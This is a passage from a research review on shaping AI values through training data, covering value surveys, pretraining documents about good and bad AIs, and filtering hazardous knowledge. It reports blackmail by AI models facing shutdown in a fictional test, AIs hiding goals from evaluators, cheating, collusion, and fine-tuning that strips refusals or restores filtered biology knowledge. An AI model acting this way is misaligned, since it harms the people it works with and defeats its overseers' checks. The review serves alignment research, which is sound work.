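In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) wanted models to reflect the values of Sri Lanka, which has several ethnic groups and religions. They started with an online survey in Sinhala (the majority language), Tamil and English, covering 51 candidate values drawn from international surveys and chatbot suggestions. The survey had 205 respondents, fewer than the 385 they had hoped for.

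The team kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. Respect for elders got 97% and hospitality 94%, while peace (32%), democracy (11%) and anti-corruption (8%) fell short. The low score for peace may reflect how the question was asked rather than indifference among Sri Lankans. The researchers noticed that many people called political freedom unimportant when asked directly, but endorsed it more strongly when a question described a situation. Equality and justice passed with about 53%, which is above the cutoff by less than the survey's margin of error.

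The cut-off did not fully decide what went into the data, either. The published list of tagging keywords includes peace, political freedom and six other values that fell below 50%, and one published test question is labelled "Peace".

To build the training set, the team took 73,068 English-language news items from 2009 to 2023. GPT-5-Mini tagged 46,717 of them with a value, then turned them into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports that value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. In a check of 100 tags, three Sri Lankan annotators agreed well (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

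Every explanation had to be positive, which could make the data one-sided. In one example, a university enforces court orders and calls the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation praises this as support for authority. The example leaves out the students' side, even though the team's keywords for political freedom include the right to dissent.

Muthugala and colleagues trained on 240,000 of these examples in the two languages, along with 50,000 general Sinhala ones. They tested the models on 1,000 questions in which the model must decide whether statement A, statement B, both or neither is justifiable. Some base models often gave an answer in the wrong format. The last column assumes that the team counted those as wrong, and leaves them out:

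| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights trained | 61.0% → 86.3% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, small add-on trained | 61.0% → 79.0% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small add-on trained | 64.5% → 73.6% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, small add-on trained | 73.4% → 56.9% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the whole improvement seems to come from answering in the right format. The smaller Qwen model improved beyond that, especially when all its weights were trained. However, no control was trained only on the general Sinhala data, so better Sinhala could explain part of the gain. Aya got much worse, which the team blames on the training settings and a mismatch between writing explanations and choosing a letter.

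The test may not measure specifically Sri Lankan values very well. Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters and had none of this training, scored 95.3%. One question is about how to respond peacefully to a colleague who spreads rumours, and the wrong answer is to spread a rumour about him. People in most countries would answer that question correctly.

### Whose values to write down

These two datasets could teach different lessons about traditional medicine. Solaiman and Dennison's position on health opposes non-conventional medicine, including herbal remedies, as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. Muthugala and colleagues' health keywords include Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. A developer who wants one model for both places has to choose which approach to teach or have someone else choose.

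In PALMS, two researchers at a company, Solaiman and Dennison, chose the positions the model was taught, guided by American law and international human rights. The obvious objection is that nobody gave them a mandate to set the attitudes of a system that people use worldwide. The human ratings don't resolve this, because the raters scored how well an answer matched the positions, not whether the positions were right. Solaiman and Dennison largely agree with the objection, writing that no single entity should hold this power.

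A developer can reply that values can't be left out, so it is better to write them down where others can dispute them. The effect of WildChat and Alpaca on models' answers about immigration supports the first claim. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this case for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The public can read such a list, but can't easily see what values guided the crowdworkers who rank answers. This is a good argument for stating values openly, but it doesn't show that the developer should pick them. OpenAI's paper gives all eight positions, but the company's data policy kept 70 of the 80 examples private.

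A national set of values at least reflects the people who will use the model. *Apertus* describes an 11-article charter for controversial topics, which another model uses to judge answers. Its Swiss developers wrote the charter and surveyed 163 Swiss residents to check that people agreed with it. But a national majority can exclude a minority's values. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a country, and 95% of its members hold a value that only 35% of everyone else shares. Overall support is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 35% = 47%, so a 50% cut-off would remove that value.

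The Sri Lankan survey had 162 Sinhalese respondents and three Burghers, members of a small community of partly European descent. If all three had changed their answers, no result would have moved by more than 1.5 points, except on questions that many people skipped. The training data are not available in Tamil, although the survey was. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to add Tamil.

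Defenders of national datasets can answer that countries differ in ways that other characteristics don't capture. Some social scientists find that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others argue that nations shape values more than demographic groups do. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, offer some evidence for both sides. They compared ten commercial models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the models matched each person as 15 personal characteristics combined, and country and characteristics together explained considerably more. The models also matched richer and better-educated people more closely.

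However, the study measures how far people's answers are from a model's, and two people can be equally far from the model while disagreeing with each other. Its results are a reason to consider nationality, but not to assume that everyone in a country agrees. A fairer rule would keep a value only if most people in each major group endorse it, and report separately the values that matter to one group. That would require enough respondents from every group, and 205 volunteers are too few.

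The remaining option is to ask the public to write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a public vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants could finish after voting on at least 40 rules, and could propose new ones for others to vote on. Researchers then grouped the popular rules, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the resulting model as at least as good as one trained on the developer's own principles, but criticizes the process as still a kind of majority rule.

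Consultation partly answers that objection. People can propose rules that no researcher thought of, and the votes show where opinion splits, so an organiser could require support across groups here too. Consultation seems the most defensible of the three approaches, provided the organisers recruit enough people from minorities and publish how they turned votes into principles. It still doesn't guarantee that the finished model does what people voted for. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

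## Documents that teach values during pretraining

Solaiman and Dennison suspected that their 80 answers worked by drawing on attitudes already in GPT-3's pretraining text. If so, a developer could also add documents to that text that show the behavior they want.

The main reason to act during pretraining is that later training may hide a bad tendency without removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on models with 1.7 billion parameters, which refused most harmful requests after ordinary safety fine-tuning. The team then fine-tuned them again on harmless school mathematics problems. In the model with ordinary pretraining, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model complies with) nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. It rose only slightly in models whose pretraining data the team had changed for safety.

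Anthropic gave a similar explanation for a failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, the models acted as an AI agent that learned an engineer was having an affair and planned to shut it down, and they sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. According to the paper, when the model acted as an agent with tools, it relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably including a lot of science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

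### The alignment prior

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this fallback the alignment prior and defines it as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (one without post-training) draws from when prompted to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Misaligned behaviour includes deceiving people, seeking power and resisting correction.

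A simple way to picture the prior is as an average over the kinds of AI that the model has read about:

*p*(bad act | "you are an AI") = Σₖ *p*(character *k* | "you are an AI") × *p*(bad act | character *k*)

Suppose a model gives a 30% weight to a rogue AI that misbehaves 90% of the time, and a 70% weight to a helpful one that misbehaves 10% of the time. The model will misbehave in 34% of cases. If new documents reduce the rogue's weight to 5%, the figure falls to 14%, although the model has as much information about rogue AIs as before.

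According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a language model learns from its training corpus how AIs are likely to behave. If the corpus mostly depicts AIs as deceiving their makers, the model will predict that an AI assistant does the same. Under this hypothesis, a model used as the assistant will itself act deceptively, because it generates the assistant's behavior from those predictions.

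### Tagging and rewriting harmful text

Earlier researchers had changed pretraining for safety without focusing on stories about AI. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted a model to learn from bad text without imitating it. Their best method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence, depending on the score that an automatic detector gives it. With a detector for personal data, the sentence containing Dr Keller's phone number would get the bad tag, and her warning about bleach would get the good one. The model learns to predict tags and sentences together by minimising

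L = −Σ log *p*(*cᵢ*, *xᵢ* | *c*₁, *x*₁, …, *cᵢ*₋₁, *xᵢ*₋₁)

where *xᵢ* is a sentence and *cᵢ* is its tag. When someone uses the model, the developer starts its output with the good tag.

In models with 124 million parameters, this reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the tags earlier also helped. The score for leaking personal data was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 when the team introduced them halfway through, and 0.0023 when it used them only for the last tenth. Removing the bad text also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. The team used the same detector to assign the tags and score the results, so the scores do not reflect anything the detector misses.

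Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then had a Llama model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about ethics. In one rewrite, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Rewriting is meant to preserve the facts, but the opening of this conversation mentions neither the town nor the year.

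The team added these kinds of data one at a time and measured the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus tags inside harmful text | about 8% |

Training on safe pages alone made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The safe pages also cover fewer subjects, which may have contributed. As a further safeguard, software can use the tags in the last row to discard the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. When the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, which is more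 evidence for starting early.

The best time to introduce such changes can depend on how the model's output is generated. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started them after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. With ordinary decoding, the later starts often produced the most robust models. Starting at the beginning worked better when the developer also steered the output towards safe text.

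### Adding good and bad AIs to the corpus

Tice and colleagues tested the self-fulfilling hypothesis directly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. The first model was trained on ordinary data. For the second, they removed documents about AI using a blocklist of terms such as "OpenAI" and "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The last two models were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of tokens and showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

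Their test has 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each question it wrote, the team generated thousands of documents, such as news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. Documents showing good conduct often describe the AI considering the bad option and explaining why it declines.

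The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last two columns give results for post-trained models that were prompted to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
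|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. This is decent evidence that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions, although the textbook questions have the same format as the others and cover similar risks.

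The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from random answers. Always picking the first option would also give 50%, because the team asked each question in both orders. The ordinary base model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, so some of its difference from the model without AI text may come from this bias and not from what it learned about AIs.

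### What post-training did to the effect

Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference tuning, and both stages included some safety examples. It narrowed the gap between training on good examples and training on ordinary data from 36 points to about 24 on the matched questions.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained with bad examples chose the misaligned answer less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. But the result depended on timing. When they added the bad examples only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training, the model chose the misaligned answer 74% of the time before post-training and still did so 43% of the time afterwards.

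Good examples also had a large effect when added late in training. Adding 500 million tokens of them in that last stage, about a tenth of the full amount, reduced the base model's rate to 1%. The rate rose to 9% after post-training, matching that of the model that had seen good examples throughout. The team attributes the rise to a mismatch between the two kinds of training, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concern toxic content and dangerous requests rather than AIs that seek power. The effect of late additions means that developers can try out a set of documents without repeating pretraining.

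The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when Tice and colleagues included good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. The largest drops were 11 points each, on a test of everyday physical reasoning and one of school science. The team could afford only one run per condition, at roughly $35,000 each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

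Three further results limit what the method can claim:

- Unmodified 7-billion-parameter Olmo models also scored low with the same prompt, at 8% for Olmo 2 and 13% for Olmo 3. Good ordinary training can therefore achieve much the same score.
- Fine-tuning on harmful advice made all four models broadly misaligned, and the good examples gave no consistent protection.
- Further fine-tuning on harmless questions and Python code did not return any of the models to its earlier rate.

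The last result seems to conflict with the fragility that Maini and colleagues found. But Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, while Tice and colleagues measured choices between two answers, and the two studies used different fine-tuning data. It remains unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning brings back an earlier tendency.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents to train a much more capable model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. A third copy did not go through this stage. In one document from the first set, an AI monitor named Astra chooses honesty over deception while reviewing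 another AI's code. In one from the second set, a monitor notices a security flaw and keeps quiet about it.

All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good documents did best and the copy trained on bad ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies chose the aligned answer much more often.

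The order mostly disappeared on seven chat evaluations, which included compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and a version of the blackmail scenario. Both copies trained on documents behaved as well as or better than the copy trained without them. The copy trained on good documents did clearly better than the one trained on bad documents only in the blackmail scenario. The copy trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs that affect people's well-being.

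The agent evaluations included tests of whether the models secretly broke rules and whether they cheated on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. Training on good documents gave the best results on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but the worst on a test of checking long documents.

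OpenAI has no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes produced better conduct. Both sets of documents may make misalignment a more prominent topic for the model, so that it learns good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. This could also explain why Maini and colleagues' safe-only model did badly and why early bad examples helped in Tice and colleagues' study. Another possibility is that the documents teach the model to recognise tests and behave well in them, which would be much less reassuring.

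### Why the two studies disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, late |
| Mixed with ordinary text? | Yes | No |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety examples |
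| Does the model reason before it answers? | No | Yes |
| Tests | Mainly two-answer questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent evaluations |

Differences between the teams' tests probably explain most of the disagreement. Where both teams used the same questions, the documents moved the results in the same direction. Tice and colleagues ran no agent evaluations because their models were too small to act as agents. They asked open-ended chat questions only after fine-tuning the models on harmful advice. Their results therefore don't show whether the effect would have carried over to ordinary chats or agent tasks.

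The amount of text alone is a poor explanation. OpenAI used only slightly fewer tokens than Tice and colleagues did in their late stage, which produced some of their largest effects. However, a larger model may need more text.

The stronger starting point also matters, because a model that already chooses the aligned answer most of the time has less room to improve. Reasoning could weaken the prior too, since a model that works through a problem doesn't have to rely on its first association with the word "AI". Without safety training, the model may also have lacked something that the documents would have strengthened. OpenAI's experiment changed all of these factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

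### Documents about a model's own constitution

Kutasov and colleagues obtained better results with a different kind of document. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long statement of the character and values the company wants its mainline, general-access Claude models to have. The researchers had language models write many documents discussing this constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that follow it. They trained a base model on these and then on a small set of ordinary chats.

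A large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many depicted difficult conversations with users. They narrated the character's reasons and inner life, including how it sets boundaries and handles criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

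When the team trained the model on the same content rewritten as questions and answers, it recalled the constitution less accurately and made more up. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model learns facts from documents, as it did in pretraining, whereas chats mainly teach it how to use knowledge it already has. The model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so it had not fully taken on the character described in the documents.

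The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had no such tasks, which may be why the two companies' results differ. The results do agree on blackmail, where good documents also helped in OpenAI's test. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it improved its other safety training at the same time, so the good behaviour of those models is weak evidence that the documents themselves helped.

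Fiction did much worse in Tice and colleagues' study. They tried public-domain novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These had far less effect than documents about the situations in the test. Novels are mostly plot and scenery, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from one to a question about its own successor. Anthropic's stories focused on the AI's reasoning, and its models were more capable.

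### How easily later data can override the documents

A developer can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so documents would be most valuable if they determined what a model learns from incomplete examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) credits *Model Spec midtraining* (Chloe Li and colleagues, 2026) with first showing that documents about a model's specification can do this. It also reports that *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when someone put the model under pressure.

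Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes AI dispatchers that follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages. The other describes dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. The team trained each model on 190 million tokens from one of the sets, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both motives equally well.

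The team then gave the models cases where the two motives conflict. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples.

Next, the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The rate at which one model followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate at which the other sought profit fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

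The figure of 2% makes the effect sound more surprising than it is, because the other 98% of the examples say nothing about which motive is right. If the model weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, its odds would be

*p*(charter | examples) / *p*(profit | examples) = [ *p*(charter) / *p*(profit) ] × Π [ *p*(example | charter) / *p*(example | profit) ]

Ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged. If each of the 164 others is 5% more likely under the profit motive, together they multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000, which outweighs starting odds of nine to one. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows why a few consistent examples can overcome a strong prior.

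Real post-training data may well contain such examples, for instance when raters prefer an answer that flatters them. Those examples will not all favour the same motive, whereas the ones in this experiment did. But when the team made 10% of the examples favour the charter and 10% favour profit, both models' original motives still weakened.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples involved only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the team removed examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions of them. In a second setting, a fictional version of the programming language Python, fine-tuning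 on some of the rules made models follow the remaining ones less.

In one model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Versions that reasoned sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These findings make reinforcement learning a more likely cause of OpenAI's weak results. However, Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also copied public methods, and expect that leading developers have better ones.

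### Labelling bad conduct in advance

If a few bad examples can undo what the documents taught, a developer might try adding documents that tell the model how to interpret those examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary to name a "quarantine" mode. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode and otherwise behave well. In one document, an AI in quarantine mode tells a man with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher's note adds that outside this mode the AI would tell him to seek emergency care.

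Next, the team fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, and told it in the prompt that it was in quarantine mode. In some versions, the answers also had a harmless feature, such as being in German. The team wanted the model to keep using German outside quarantine mode, but not to give bad advice there.

This partly worked in a model with 120 billion parameters. Without the quarantine prompt, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Misconduct on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%, and the harmless style still carried over. But the results did not replicate reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt could bring back the bad conduct.

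The team got better results with a simpler method. They put an instruction to give harmful advice in front of each bad training example, so that the instruction could account for the advice, and left it out after training. This reduced risky advice more than the documents did, kept misconduct on other subjects about as low, and transferred the harmless style better. So far, then, a developer who already knows which examples are bad has little reason to write 300 million tokens of documents about them.

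## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Documents about well-behaved AIs are meant to change how a model tends to behave. Developers worried about misuse can also limit what a model knows by removing text on a dangerous subject before pretraining. Researchers call that subject the forget domain and everything the model should still learn the retain domain.

### Refusal, suppression and ignorance

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question for quite different reasons:

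| | What the developer did | Is the knowledge still in the model? | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Trained the model to decline | Yes | Training it to comply |
| Suppression | Altered the trained model to block the knowledge | Largely, in a form that is hard to reach | A short fine-tuning run |
| Ignorance | Removed the text before pretraining | No, or only in fragments | Teaching it the subject |

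Refusal and suppression may be enough when people can use a model only through a company's own service, because the company can also screen requests, ban users and withdraw a faulty version. None of this works once anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI reversed in April 2025, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

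Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave gpt-oss a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The model then almost never refused them, and its other abilities stayed intact.

Suppressing a trained model's knowledge is not much more robust. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity whenever it processes text about a chosen subject, in this case hazardous biology. When they then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly failed. The same articles did not increase hazardous knowledge in models that had never seen the hazardous text, so the suppressed model must have still had the knowledge rather than learned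 it from the articles.

### A word list followed by a classifier

To train models without knowledge of dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had collected as a proxy for that knowledge. They used a Llama model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers and check that each term was relevant. They kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their uses in these papers rather than in general biology papers, and flagged any document that contained two or more of them.

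A small classifier could then review the flagged documents. The team trained it on 198,184 examples. These included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because hazardous facts on the web may not be written like a journal paper. The team removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it a probability of about 1% or more of being hazardous.

They combined these stages in several ways. The strong filter deletes everything the word list flags without using the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%. Even using both stages throughout, including building the classifier, took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

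The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore had three other models answer without seeing the questions and discarded the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868. They also built a version that never shows the model the four options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

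| Filter | Cleaned multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the test scored each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because ordinary biology knowledge is enough to rule out some wrong options. The unfiltered model also had little of the dangerous knowledge to begin with. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a popular model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the cleaned questions.

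### What 10,000 steps of resistance is worth

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the collected papers in two passes, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it up to that point, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training.

This is a small amount, about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time if the data are ready to use. They found something similar in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data clearly weakened the models' performance on viruses, more so in larger models, but fine-tuning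 restored it for less than $80 even in the largest.

O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this point about computing costs, but reply that the data may be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are deliberately harmless, so a hazardous collection would presumably need scarcer expertise. Nobody has measured how much good data an attacker needs, though. If this reply is right, filtering mainly hinders people who lack the expertise to assemble the missing material and would do little against a well-funded group of biologists. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt.

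### Why filtering facts works better than filtering bad conduct

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose model became slightly less safe when they trained it only on harmless pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters are meant to prevent different things. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model can't infer it without them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no particular fact, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text or from a few examples in a prompt.

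This is a hypothesis, but it fits a follow-up test. The team tried to make Maini and colleagues' models comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning was only slightly less effective on the model trained on filtered data than on the ordinary one, and putting examples in the prompt was more effective.

### False documents did not help

Adding false information to the training data might make a model more ignorant than removing true information alone. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a layperson would find plausible. The other kept the topic of each paragraph but filled it with school biology that didn't belong there, so that a passage about a bacterium might discuss chloroplasts and the Golgi body. They mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data.

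The false documents made relearning slightly slower on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests they didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess which answer sounded right. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. That may be why synthetic documents worked better for Tice and colleagues, whose thousands of stories all showed AIs making the same kind of choice.

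### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A news report about farming might contain one sentence on a disease. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole report, but a token filter can remove just that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two approaches using medicine as a harmless example of knowledge to remove. Medicine suits this test because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure its removal, and because it is closely related to biology, which the filter should leave intact.

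They tried two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking hides it from the loss, as in the earlier example of Dr Keller's phone number. Removal does this too, and also replaces the word with a "hidden" marker. Suppose the forget domain were toxic gases and the text were the Keller notice:

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | Nothing | Nothing |
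| Loss masking | The whole notice | Everything except the last sentence |
| Removal | The notice, with markers in place of the last sentence | Everything except the last sentence |

Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model can still learn something about the forbidden words by reading them. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling single words is harder than labelling pages. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases like "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on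 these labels to filter the whole corpus. Like Privacy Filter, the classifier uses the text on both sides of each word, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on whether the text is about medicine or computer security. The classifier achieved an F1 of 89%.

The token filter did better than the document filter at every setting compared. For the same loss of medical ability, the model lost less of its ability in biology.

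### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a loss of computing power. Let *C* be the computation that went into a filtered model, and let *L* be its loss on medical text. Then find *C*₀(*L*), the computation at which an ordinary, unfiltered model reaches the same loss. The slowdown is

*C* / *C*₀(*L*)

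For the largest model it was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford gave each model text in proportion to its size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 1.8 billion / √7,000, or about 21 million. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. Since 21 million is well below the smallest model they trained, the figure of 7,000 seems to rely on extrapolation and is safer to treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

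The slowdown grew with model size, because ordinary models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they get larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. On open questions, the model trained with token removal gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the ordinary one, and one filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

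The effect of filtering on much larger models is less clear. Rathi and Radford warn that these models might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, and Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether larger models need more thorough filters. Rathi and Radford also flipped some labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text.

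### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may still give medical advice, as in the bone cyst example, though developers would usually prefer it to decline. Rathi and Radford tested the natural expectation that a model must know a subject to recognise questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones.

The model trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions better than the ordinary model did, refusing them about twice as often while answering everyday questions as usual. The model trained on filtered documents learned this badly, and refused everyday questions almost as often as medical ones.

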